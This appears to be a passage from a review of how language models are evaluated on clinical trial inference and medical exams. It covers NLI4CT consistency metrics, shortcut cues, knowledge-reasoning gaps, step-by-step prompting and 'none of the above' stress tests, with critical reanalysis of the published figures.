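Consistency ignores whether the answers are right. A system that wrongly rejects both "14 days" and "2 weeks" is perfectly consistent.

The published consistency scores actually measure accuracy. In an *Erratum* (2024), the organizers explain that their code compared each answer with the correct label instead of with the system's answer to the original. The table below gives both scores for three imaginary systems.

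The calculation needs the number of statements of each kind. *SEME at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) counts 1,591 entailments and 3,409 contradictions among the 5,000 altered statements, so always answering "contradiction" would be right 68% of the time. *DKE-Research at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) divides the same statements into groups of 4,136 and 864, according to whether the alteration changed the label. Its column headings appear to be swapped. The smaller group must be the one whose labels change, because only about half of the 1,776 contradictory rewordings start from a true statement.

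All 864 changes go from entailment to contradiction, since the organizers labeled every contradictory rewording "contradiction". The other 4,136 statements are 1,591 entailments and 2,545 contradictions.

| Imaginary system | F1 on the originals | Faithfulness | Consistency by the formula | Consistency as first scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "entailment" | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Guesses at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
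| Judges every original correctly but answers "contradiction" to anything reworded | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The first system is perfectly consistent because it never changes its answer. The third is perfectly faithful because "contradiction" is the right answer whenever a label changes, but its consistency is 2,545/4,136 ≈ 0.62 because it gets every reworded true statement wrong.

Using both measures together helps but doesn't solve the problem. With consistency as first scored, the third system would average 0.81 across the two measures, which would have placed it fourth among the 25 systems in the organizers' results table. It would get the same average if it guessed on the originals, because that version of consistency leaves them out and faithfulness counts only the ones the system got right.

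### What the 2024 systems scored

The table shows seven of the 25 systems. The last column gives each system's accuracy on the 4,136 altered statements whose label did not change. The organizers first published this measure as "consistency".

| Team | Model | F1 on the originals | Faithfulness | Consistency as first scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FZI-WIM | Mixtral 8x7B, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
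| Edinburgh | GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| NYCU-NLP | SOLAR 10.7B, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| RGAT | GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| UniBuc | SOLAR 10.7B, two examples | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| iML | SciFive, fine-tuned | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Concordia | BART, fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

UniBuc and iML have almost the same F1, but iML still predicted "entailment" for 72% of the rewordings that should have changed its answer. F1 doesn't show this because favoring "entailment" raises the score. Predicting "entailment" every time gives an F1 of 0.667, only slightly below iML's 0.70.

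Concordia's system almost never answered "contradiction". Its published consistency of 0.39 is about what the first imaginary system would get, but the intended formula would have given it a score close to 1. *CLaC at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Marks, Davari and Kosseim, 2024), from the same team, describes models designed to maximize faithfulness and consistency, which ranked first on faithfulness but low on F1. The team therefore produced systems at both extremes of faithfulness, and neither kind judged the original statements well.

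The Edinburgh team, Gema, Hong and colleagues (2024), achieved the strongest zero-shot result. They also developed a way of fine-tuning smaller models that raised F1 and consistency, but GPT-4 still scored higher on faithfulness and consistency. RGAT scored lower with GPT-4, which suggests that the prompt matters too.

GPT-4's faithfulness of 0.95 means it nearly always rejected a false rewording of a statement it had correctly accepted. Its 0.78 in the last column means it was wrong about 22% of the altered statements whose label stayed the same. This doesn't measure how often GPT-4 changed its answer. If it was also right about 78% of the originals, its true consistency could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1. It would be 0.56 if GPT-4 never got both versions of a statement wrong, and 1 if it got the same statements wrong in both versions.

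The organizers kept the alterations secret until testing ended, but several teams guessed what they would be and trained on similar ones. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas warn that systems trained this way may not handle other kinds of alterations.

### One team's search for shortcuts

In *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024) examined the errors of their system, which used SOLAR, an open model tuned for mathematics. They found that the model relied on simple rules. For example, its answer could change if "HER2", the name of a protein important in breast cancer, was written as "her2".

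In their clearest example, a trial report gives a 21-day treatment cycle, but the model accepted a statement that the cycle lasts 30 days. When the researchers tried other numbers in the statement, the model accepted 28 and 31 but rejected the others they tried between 26 and 34. All three accepted numbers are lengths of a month, so the model was apparently matching familiar durations instead of comparing the statement's number with the report's. When the researchers changed the 21 in the report and kept the statement the same, the model accepted the statement every time, even when the new number made no sense.

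The second change is more revealing because the model's answer did not depend on the report, which entirely determined the correct answer. But this is a single case, and the problem appeared only when the prompt included two worked examples.

The system was right on 80% of contradictory rephrasings, 70% of paraphrases and 67% of numerical paraphrases. Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues conclude that it tended to mistake any change of wording for a contradiction. The evidence for this is weak for ordinary paraphrases, because the system was right on only about 71% of the originals, so paraphrasing barely lowered its accuracy.

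Numerical paraphrases provide better evidence. The team's figures for precision (0.47) and recall (0.63) are compatible with 67% accuracy only if the two are swapped. In that case, the system recognized 47% of true statements after a change of numbers or units, compared with 66% after an ordinary paraphrase. But statements with numbers may have been harder to begin with.

The researchers cite perfect recall on the contradictory rewordings as a further sign of oversensitivity. But every statement in that group has the same label, so any system that gets at least one answer right must have either perfect precision or perfect recall.

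They are more cautious about faithfulness, noting that a model could raise it by answering "contradiction" more often. Their results fit this explanation. Without examples in the prompt, SOLAR had a faithfulness of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.63. With two examples, faithfulness fell to 0.83 while F1 rose to 0.71.

### Doubts about the altered statements

Some of the labels may be wrong, because a statement that contradicts a false one can be true. If a trial lasts 14 days, "the trial lasts 3 hours" is false, and "the trial does not last 3 hours" contradicts it and is true. The organizers' rule would still label the second statement a contradiction. About 912 of the altered statements (1,776 − 864) are contradictory rewordings of false originals. Many are probably also false, as "the trial lasts a year" would be, but the published counts don't show how many are true.

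The organizers also treat the appended definitions as true background knowledge that leaves the label unchanged, which is open to dispute. Their choice is reasonable if a reader may use medical knowledge, as MedNLI's clinicians did. But a strict reader could object that the trial report doesn't contain the definition, and in NLI4CT unsupported statements are usually labeled as contradictions. Half of the 1,500 appended definitions are attached to true statements. A system that rejected all 750 of these but was otherwise perfect would have a consistency of only 0.82.

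The prompt that asked ChatGPT for paraphrases included sample answers that change the meaning. One sample rewrites the statement that the trial "does not specify an age range" as a statement that patients aged 30 to 60 can be eligible. If the trial admits anyone over 18, the original is false but the paraphrase is true. Human reviewers corrected errors, but they may have missed some.

The same problem can affect newer tests. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) measures whether models give the same answers to medical questions after GPT-4o-mini has paraphrased them. In its worked example, a newborn has a small jaw and a cleft palate. One paraphrase replaces these findings with "distinct facial features", and the model changes its answer. The study counts this as instability, but the paraphrase appears to remove details that a doctor would need.

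Altered statements can also contain new cues. In one example from the organizers' prompts, a 5% reduction in the share of cells with a certain protein becomes a 105% reduction, which is impossible, so a model can reject the statement without reading the report. A statement-only baseline on the altered statements would show how common such cues are, but the task paper doesn't include one.

Even with perfect labels, NLI4CT-P could not show directly that a system uses the report, because only the statement changes. A system that judged statements by their plausibility might accept "14 days" and reject "3 hours" for any trial. The direct test is to change the premise and keep the statement, as Srikanth and Rudinger did for everyday English. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* applies a similar idea to trial matching. It measures how often the matcher changes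 its answer to "eligible" when a case is edited so that the patient should be eligible. This also tests a change towards a positive answer, which faithfulness in NLI4CT-P never does. A clinician checked a sample of the edits.

### Prompting and fine-tuning since 2024

More recent work on these trial reports has focused on improving models' answers. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Natural Language Inference for Large Language Models* (Jullien, Freitas and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of prompting and fine-tuning models on NLI4CT. The 2025 preprint gives the detailed scores as F1 averaged over both labels, so always answering "entailment" would score only 0.33.

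The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini and four small models of at most 3.8 billion parameters each. They prompted the models in five ways: to give only the label, to reason step by step, to criticize and revise a draft, to alternate reasoning with checks against the report, or to translate the problem into a semi-logical form.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini | Phi-4-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
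| Label only | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.542 |
| Step by step | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.729 |
| Draft, criticism, revision | 0.780 | 0.672 | 0.700 |
| Reasoning with checks | 0.798 | 0.686 | 0.719 |
| Semi-logical form | 0.759 | 0.598 | 0.662 |

Prompting GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step raised its score by 16 points, probably because it made better use of the report. Cues in the statements are an unlikely explanation, because the statements were the same under both prompts and BERT got only 60.6% of them right without the reports. Across all the models, the choice of prompt accounted for 44% of the variation in F1 that remained after accounting for model and fine-tuning.

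The researchers fine-tuned each small model on 500 worked answers by GPT-4o-mini. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Fine-tuning raised average scores by 8 to 12 points for every prompt that asked for reasoning, but lowered them by about 2 points for the label-only prompt. If the statements' style predicted the labels, training on labels alone should have helped. The drop is therefore modest evidence that NLI4CT has few easily learned cues, although 500 examples may be too few to reveal them.

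Jullien and colleagues kept a worked answer if its final label was correct, without checking the reasoning. With only two labels, a model can often reach the right one by faulty reasoning, and the small models could have learned that reasoning.

Fine-tuning on NLI4CT also raised scores in 24 of 32 comparisons on MedNLI and a trial-matching dataset. The preprint states that no score fell by more than 3 points, but its results include a fall of 6 points. *Assessing the Difficulty of Inference Types in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that, on clinical trial statements, inferences involving logic lowered the scores of three Qwen models, while numerical inferences lowered those of Flan-T5-XL and Mixtral.

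The prompting study used NLI4CT's 500 original test statements, so it did not measure whether step-by-step reasoning also improves faithfulness or consistency. The scores in the competition table come from models nearly three years old. Current models may do much better, as they did on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's cue-free pairs, but trial reports can also require converting units, adding up adverse events and comparing two groups of patients.

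## Do models know the medicine but fail to apply it?

Language models sometimes state a medical fact correctly and then fail to apply it, but how often they do so is uncertain. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) make the strongest claim for this failure in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*. The six models they tested judged direct statements of medical knowledge with 91.8% accuracy but averaged 25% on inference items that required the same knowledge. Disputable labels in two of the study's four groups of items could account for up to about half of that gap.

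### Four families of inference

The three researchers, who had also organized the 2024 competition on trial reports, wrote templates for four families of inference and made ten items from each.

| Family | What the model must do | Premise | Statement | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | Tell an observed result from a proven effect | 8 of 20 wounds healed by day 14 with silver sulfadiazine | The drug speeds up healing | Contradiction |
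| Compositional grounding | Judge drug, dose and patient together | A woman with severe kidney disease takes a high dose of metformin | The treatment should help her | Contradiction |
| Epistemic verification | Weigh evidence against a clinician's opinion | A patient has fever, painful urination and *E. coli* in her urine, but her physician suspects a pulled muscle | She has a urinary tract infection | Entailment |
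| Risk state abstraction | Weigh how severe an event is as well as how common | 20 of 70 patients had injection site pain and 3 had heart attacks | Injection site pain was the highest risk | Contradiction |

Each item also had two knowledge probes, one stating the relevant medical point correctly and a control stating it falsely. The models tested were o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered every question ten times under each of two prompts, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning.

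### One patient, two questions

The metformin item shows how the two kinds of question differ. The patient is a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who takes 1000 mg of metformin twice a day. Her eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, is 25. When eGFR is below 30, metformin carries a much higher risk of lactic acidosis, a rare but potentially fatal side effect.

The statement in the inference item is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar control, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys in the long term. The intended label is contradiction, because the dose is unsafe for her. One answer was contradiction, for the same reason. Another was neutral, with the explanation that metformin is commonly used to control blood sugar but is not known for protecting the kidneys.

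The probe has the same premise, but the model must classify as true or false the statement that this dose is contraindicated because severe kidney impairment raises the risk of lactic acidosis. The control statement is that the dose is acceptable and does not raise the risk. The models answered 96% of this family's probes correctly.

### The argument from consistent errors

The table averages the study's detailed results over all six models and both prompts.

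| Family | Accuracy on inference items | Best single score | Accuracy on probes | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 0.46 | 0.77 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Compositional grounding | 0.05 | 0.19 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Epistemic verification | 0.24 | 0.33 (Llama 3.2) | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Risk state abstraction | 0.09 | 0.27 (Llama 3.2) | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The paper's text gives slightly different averages: 0.49 for causal attribution, 0.04 for compositional grounding and 0.25 overall. The detailed results average 0.21 overall.

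Consistency is the share of a model's ten answers to an item that agree with its most common answer. The paper reports a mean of 0.87, while a model guessing among three labels would average about 0.5. The errors are therefore systematic, and Jullien and colleagues infer that the models follow fixed shortcuts. For example, a model may treat any reported success rate as proof that a drug works, defer to the physician, or equate the most common side effect with the greatest risk. They conclude that current models lack the structured internal representations needed to combine facts.

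Some of the quoted answers do show such errors. In one, a model accepted that silver sulfadiazine speeds up healing because 40% of the wounds had healed. In another, a model rejected the diagnosis of urinary tract infection because the physician disagreed, despite the positive urine culture. But consistency alone doesn't show that a model uses a shortcut, because a model that interprets "neutral" strictly would also repeat its answers, and they could all be wrong according to the answer key. The researchers also didn't examine the models' internal workings, so their conclusion about representations goes beyond their evidence.

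### When "neutral" may be the right answer

The causal attribution labels conflict with the paper's definitions, under which a contradicted statement must be false if the premise is true. If 8 of 20 wounds heal and there is no control group, the drug may have helped or the wounds may have healed by themselves, so the label should be neutral.

The template still labels such claims as contradictions, but the paper's discussion calls a neutral answer to the silver sulfadiazine item correct. The paper does not explain how the researchers scored neutral answers or report how many wrong answers were neutral. The researchers may have kept NLI4CT's convention of labelling unsupported claims as contradictions, but their new prompt offers "neutral" as an option and does not mention the convention.

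The metformin label is also open to dispute. A drug can be too dangerous to prescribe and still lower blood sugar, so a model could recognize the danger and reasonably answer that the premise does not show whether the benefits will occur.

"Neutral" is never the correct label in the four templates, so a program that always chose it would score zero. Always answering "contradiction" would score 100% on causal attribution and compositional grounding. These labels may explain why Llama 3.2, the smallest model and the weakest on the probes, had the best scores in the other two families, though those scores are no higher than the 0.33 expected from guessing. The larger models scored below chance in most families, as they would if they regularly chose "neutral".

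A simple calculation limits how much the labels in the first two families could matter. Suppose that every wrong answer in them was "neutral" and should have counted as correct. The overall average would then rise by

(1 − 0.46)/4 + (1 − 0.05)/4 ≈ 0.37.

The change would remove slightly more than half of the gap between probes and inference items, which is 0.92 − 0.21 = 0.71. The true effect must be smaller, because some wrong answers were "entailment". For causal attribution, the effect would be zero if the researchers had already counted neutral answers as correct.

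Labels in the other families are disputable too. In trial reports, "risk" often means how frequently an event occurs, and by that definition injection site pain was the highest risk. Another item describes a man on holiday with months of nasal congestion, tiredness and muscle pain. The claim that he needs urgent outpatient evaluation is labelled as entailed, because he might have a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. A reader who takes entailment to mean "must be true" could reasonably choose neutral.

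### Other differences between probes and items

The probes have two possible answers and the inference items have three, so guessing would score 50% on the probes and 33% on the items. A gap remains after correcting for this. The models got 84% of the way from chance to a perfect score on the probes, but their average on the items was below chance.

The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. The probe prompt tells the model to use "established medical knowledge", but the inference prompt asks only how the statement relates to the premise. The probes also mention the point that the model must supply unprompted in the inference item, such as the missing comparison group or the danger to the kidneys. Recognizing a fact when it is stated is easier than realizing unprompted that it is relevant, so we should expect some gap even from a careful reader.

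The probes may also contain an artifact. In every template, the true probe is the more cautious one. It states that the result does not prove the drug works, that the dose is dangerous, or that the disease is not ruled out, while the false probe dismisses the doubt or danger. A model could therefore get every probe right by accepting cautious statements, without using the premise. The paper does not report a baseline that would detect this.

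Ten items per family is also a small sample, and repeating each question does not add new items. A model that failed all ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 28%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Newer models have replaced those in the study, so its results are limited evidence about current ones.

### What happens when models get the rules

The closest thing to a replication is *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), from the same group. Jullien, Xu and colleagues doubled the number of items to 80 and retested four of the six models. Accuracy was again low. With step-by-step prompting, the models averaged 49% on causal attribution and 10% on compositional grounding.

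The researchers then built a system that identifies an item's family, solves the item using written rules for that family, and checks and corrects the answer. With this system, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on causal attribution rose from 68% to 98%. DeepSeek-R1's score on compositional grounding rose from 26% to 90% when the researchers gave the system each item's family.

They take these gains as evidence that models can apply their knowledge if the reasoning is structured for them. But the rules for causal attribution also specify that an unsupported causal claim counts as a contradiction. The original prompt left out this labelling convention, so some of the gain may come from learning how to label the items. Even the wrong rules helped on epistemic verification, where models using another family's rules scored 68% to 75%, far above their scores with no rules.

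The follow-up does not settle what the labels should be. Its worked example of causal attribution endorses a neutral answer to the claim that a drug "was effective and well tolerated", though the template calls for contradiction. The standard of proof also varies between items. In one item, a physician diagnoses a heart attack in a man with discomfort after meals, no cardiac symptoms and no reported heart tests. The expected label for the claim that he has had a heart attack is contradiction. Yet an item in the first study treats pneumonia as still possible in a woman with signs of a kidney infection, because no further tests have ruled it out.

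Some of the risk results also look wrong. When the system was told the family, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% after the correction step, and the two GPT-4o models' scores also fell by exactly half. But according to another table, the correction step changed none of these answers.

### A more direct test with cancer drugs

*From Mutation to Medication* (Ashrafi and Daneshjou, 2026) tested whether models act on a fact they have just stated. Some mutations make a tumor resistant to a drug. For example, a tumor with the T315I mutation in the ABL1 gene will not respond to imatinib. For 312 such cases, the researchers asked seven models whether the mutation was associated with resistance to the drug and, in a separate call, asked them for a treatment recommendation. The table shows how often four of the models endorsed the drug, either recommending it strongly or suggesting that doctors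 consider it.

| Model | After stating that the mutation causes resistance | After saying it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.9% | 58.9% |
| o4-mini | 9.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.3% | 20.7% |

How well recommendations match stated knowledge depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5 and o4-mini usually acted on what they had stated, but the two GPT-4o models endorsed the drug more often after stating that it would not work.

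GPT-4o followed whichever conclusion the prompt attributed to it. Its endorsement rate fell from 60.5% to 0.9% when the researchers quoted its own statement of resistance back to it, but rose to 95.2% when they told it that it had reached the opposite conclusion. The drop therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o had the knowledge and only needed a reminder. Ashrafi and Daneshjou warn that the mismatch describes the models' outputs and does not demonstrate that the models hold knowledge they fail to apply.

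The study also included cases where the mutation makes a tumor sensitive to the drug, so it can identify models that endorse drugs regardless of the mutation. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, endorsed 81.4% of the drugs that should fail and 82.3% of those that should work. The dissociation study has no such check for compositional grounding, because every treatment in those items is unsuitable and "contradiction" is always the correct answer.

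The results here also depended on the answer key. A second database contained assessments of 175 of the 312 cases but confirmed resistance in only 41. Four models endorsed the drug in at most 2.4% of those 41 cases. The confirmed cases tend to have stronger evidence, which may also make them easier.

### How common is the problem?

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) looked for the mismatch within single answers to questions about cancer care. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. These rates are far smaller than the gap in the 2025 study, and they may be overestimates, since the reasoning can mention a step without identifying it as correct.

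Studies that classify errors are less consistent. *LiveMedBench* (2026) examined the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of six models. Among the leading models, 35% to 48% of errors came from failing to account for the patient's circumstances, and at most 8% came from gaps in knowledge. GPT-4.1 helped classify the errors, so these shares depend partly on its judgment. In contrast, *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) found that knowledge errors caused most failures in every version of the model it tested. Training on textbook-style material increased the share of reasoning errors, which could mean the model had learned facts it could not yet use.

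*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, on the coded records of 277 real patients, and an expert clinician checked its work. The model flagged every patient who had a medication problem, but it got all the problems and remedies right for only 46.9% of patients. Failures to reason about the patient's context, such as applying standard guidelines without adjusting them to the individual, outnumbered factual errors by six to one. This fits the idea that models fail to apply medical knowledge they have, although only one clinician judged the answers and the study did not test knowledge separately.

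Two other studies found that scores fall as tasks get closer to a treatment decision. In *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), the median score was 48% for recognizing evidence, 18% for working out the patient's condition and 12% for choosing the next actions. *GAPS* (2025) reports that scores dropped sharply when models went from explaining medicine to making a decision for a specific patient. These declines are not a reliable measure of how much knowledge models fail to use, because the later tasks may be harder or require additional facts.

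### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

If a model has the right knowledge but doesn't use it, asking it to reason before answering might help. In the dissociation study, this raised average accuracy only from 19.6% to 22.6%. The small gain fits the researchers' view that models cannot combine facts. It also fits a problem with the labels, since the answer key treats unsupported claims as contradictions and a model would not discover this by reasoning more.

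Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested step-by-step prompting much more widely, on 95 models and 87 tasks in nine languages. The texts came from health records, case reports and online consultations. Each model did every task twice, once giving only an answer and once reasoning first. With reasoning, 82 of the 95 models (86.3%) scored lower on average. GPT-4o's average fell from 44.2 to 40.7, and DeepSeek-R1's from 44.2 to 42.1. The researchers retested four models with four other pairs of prompts, and reasoning lowered their scores again.

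Wu and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting harms stronger models less, but this is true only of relative losses, which averaged 5.8% for the strongest fifth of models and 9.9% for the weakest. The weakest models had larger relative losses because their scores were low to begin with. In absolute terms, the strongest fifth lost slightly more, about 2.4 points compared with 1.9.

The longer the reasoning, the further performance fell below that of direct answers to the same items. For GPT-4o, the relative drop widened from about 5% with the shortest reasoning to 15% with the longest. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to introduce an error. On three difficult tasks using hospital records, o3, used as a judge, flagged unsupported or false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning and in 23% to 28% of that from three open models. Reasoning that ended in a wrong answer also contained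 more numbers and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count.

These results don't show that reasoning harms clinical NLI in particular. The overall scores combine eight types of task, some of which, such as extracting details and writing summaries, may need little reasoning. On NLI4CT, the same kind of prompting clearly helped GPT-4o-mini. Some of the 95 models, including DeepSeek-R1, are trained to reason before answering, so for them the comparison is partly between two ways of reasoning.

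### Supplying relations between words

Another approach is to give the model knowledge that it may be missing or overlooking. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, tried this with six small open models on everyday and scientific English. They used ConceptNet, a public network of related concepts, to find links between words in the premise and words in the hypothesis. They then sorted the links into four groups:

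- The hypothesis has a more general or equivalent term, such as "animal" for "dog".
- The two terms conflict, such as "dog" and "cat".
- The hypothesis has a more specific term, such as "man" for "person".
- A term in the hypothesis has no known link to the premise.

The model answered each item four times, once with each group of links in the prompt. A decision tree, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, then combined the four answers into one. Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 63.1% to 74.7% on SNLI and from 66.4% to 78.0% on SciTail, a dataset of science questions. Stronger models gained less. Phi-3 Medium's accuracy rose from 87.4% to 87.8% on SNLI, a difference that could be due to chance.

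Much of the gain from the links depends on the decision tree, which was trained on labelled examples from the same dataset and could have learned patterns in the labelling. When Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez replaced the tree with a simple majority vote, accuracy was about the same as without the links, or worse. They argue that the links fill gaps in the models' knowledge and reasoning, but a separate test on 1,104 specially designed pairs suggests that the links themselves help only a little. Adding the grouped links to a single prompt raised Llama 3.2's accuracy from 60.0% to 61.5%, and the full method reached 63.5%.

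The method has not been shown to work on clinical text, where many inferences depend on more than the relation between two words. A model could not infer from a link between "metformin" and "diabetes drug" that the dose is unsafe for a patient with an eGFR of 25.

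## Do high scores on medical exams have the same weakness?

Medical exam questions contain cues to the answer, but simple ones such as the length of an option explain little of current models' high scores. On four Spanish specialty exams from January 2026, the best model scored 94.8%, while always picking the longest option would have scored 34.6%. Models lose accuracy, sometimes a lot, when researchers alter exam questions, but those losses are harder to interpret because an altered question may be more difficult or have more than one defensible answer.

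Most claims about medical language models now rest on exam scores, which are often close to perfect. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) objects that such exams poorly reflect the variety of clinical work, which would be true even if the questions had no cues.

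### Cues in a multiple-choice question

A typical question describes a patient and offers four or five options, one of them correct. The table lists features that can help a model find the correct option without the intended reasoning.

| Cue | How it helps | How to test for its use |
|---|---|---|
| Option length | Writers add qualifications to the correct option to make it safe from challenge, so it is often the longest | Compare questions where the longest option is right with the rest |
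| Option position | The correct option may appear in one place more often than in others | Reorder the options |
| Elimination | Some wrong options are implausible for any patient, which leaves fewer to guess among | Replace the wrong options |
| Familiar phrasing | A stock description calls up the diagnosis that usually goes with it | Reword the case |
| Unneeded image | The text already gives the answer, so a correct answer does not show that the model read the image | Withhold or swap the image |

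Elimination can also be sound reasoning when it uses the patient's details, as when a doctor rules out a diagnosis because of a test result. A model that rules out a diagnosis because the option looks odd isn't using those details.

A cue in a question does not prove that a model uses it, since a model that knows the medicine can answer without it. A drop in accuracy after a change to the question proves this only if the new question is as fair and as difficult as the old one.

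### Simple cues in the Spanish exams

*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models on 839 questions from Spain's entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. With two prompts each, this made 12 configurations, all of which answered the same 668 of 828 questions correctly.

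To find out how much the wording revealed about the correct answer, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 11 surface features. These included an option's length and position, negation, numbers, and words it shared with the question. The researchers trained the classifier on three exams and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each exam. It scored 34.4%, about the same as always choosing the longest option.

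Chance is 25% with four options, so the length of the options does carry some information. It takes a program

(0.346 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.13,

or 13% of the way from chance to a perfect score. FastText got 44% of the way on MedNLI from the hypotheses alone.

The researchers also checked whether models answered correctly more often when surface cues pointed to the right option. If models relied on these cues, the odds ratio should be above 1. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.04), which is evidence against any large reliance on the cues that the classifier measured.

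This result does not rule out subtler shortcuts, because the eleven features cannot capture whether a wrong option would seem absurd to a doctor. The models also made so few errors that there was little variation for any feature to explain. A stronger check would give a capable model the options without the question, just as a hypothesis-only baseline gives a model the hypothesis without the premise. García-Hidalgo and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models beat chance on such a test.

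The models are unlikely to have scored well on the medicine exam by memorizing its exact questions. *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination* (Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas et al., 2026) reports that the ministry released the exam on January 25 and that the models were tested two days later. GPT-5.2 got 199 of 200 questions right, compared with 194 for a group of exam teachers and 131 for the average candidate. Their training data probably included many questions from earlier years, and recurring themes may have helped the models. Healthcademia, which sells exam preparation and had its own chatbot in the comparison, funded the study.

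High scores may still mean something different for a model than for a person. The share of candidates who answered a question correctly correlated only moderately (0.40) with the share of model configurations that did. García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated what would happen if the same questions were hard for both groups and the models were simply better, and got a correlation of 0.63. Some questions are therefore hard for people and easy for models, or the reverse. This could be due to shortcuts, but it could equally be because models are trained on a wider range of text than a person reads.

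Some models favour one position in the list of answer options, whatever option appears there. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found this bias mainly in smaller models and in Grok 4. It can raise or lower a score, depending on where the correct options are.

### Taking the right answer away

In the best-known stress test, reported in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked every altered question, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. Six models answered the original and altered versions of these questions, reasoning step by step.

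All six models did worse on the altered version. Of the two trained to reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest drop, from 55 to 29, or 38 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost 26 to 37 points. The published confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, so they seem to come from a slightly different set of questions and are only a rough guide.

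Bedi and colleagues argue that a model which reasons should do equally well on both versions because the medicine is the same, but the task is different. Many exam questions ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and a model can answer them by comparing the options. To choose "none of the other answers", it must be sure that every remaining option is wrong. When the best option is gone, the second best may be a reasonable choice. This probably explains why the clinician rejected 32 of the 100 questions, and a second clinician might have rejected others. The researchers did not test doctors on the altered questions, so nobody knows how far a careful human reader's score would fall.

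A model could also have learned that "none of the above" is rarely the right answer on exams. This shortcut differs from matching a familiar case to a familiar answer, but the test cannot show which one a model used.

The drops do show that these models' scores depended on having the right answer among the options. Clinicians are not given a list of options with each patient, so this matters for clinical use whatever the cause. The weakness is not specific to medicine. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) reports strong effects from the same replacement in 16 models on multiple-choice benchmarks.

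### Do newer models still fail this test?

The models in the 2025 test are now several generations old. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a larger scale with 17 models, including GPT-5.2, which did so well on the Spanish exams. The questions came from MedQA, a set of basic biomedical questions called MedMCQA, and difficult real cases from JAMA's Clinical Challenges. The researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the above" and told the models to choose it after ruling out the others.

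On the JAMA cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time and GPT-4o about 30%, compared with 25% for guessing. All four Gemma 3 models and three of the four Qwen 2.5 models chose it less than 25% of the time, which suggests that they avoided the option. GPT-5.2's result shows that the failure persisted in a leading model from late 2025. Most of the other 16 models are much older, so the study provides little evidence of how common the problem is among current models.

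The 50% accuracy may make GPT-5.2 look worse than it is. Suppose that, as in the smaller study, "none" was the clearly correct answer to only 68% of the altered questions, and that GPT-5.2 picked another defensible option on all the rest. Its accuracy on the clear questions would then be 0.50/0.68, or about 74%. This is only an illustration, since the JAMA cases may have a different share of doubtful questions than MedQA.

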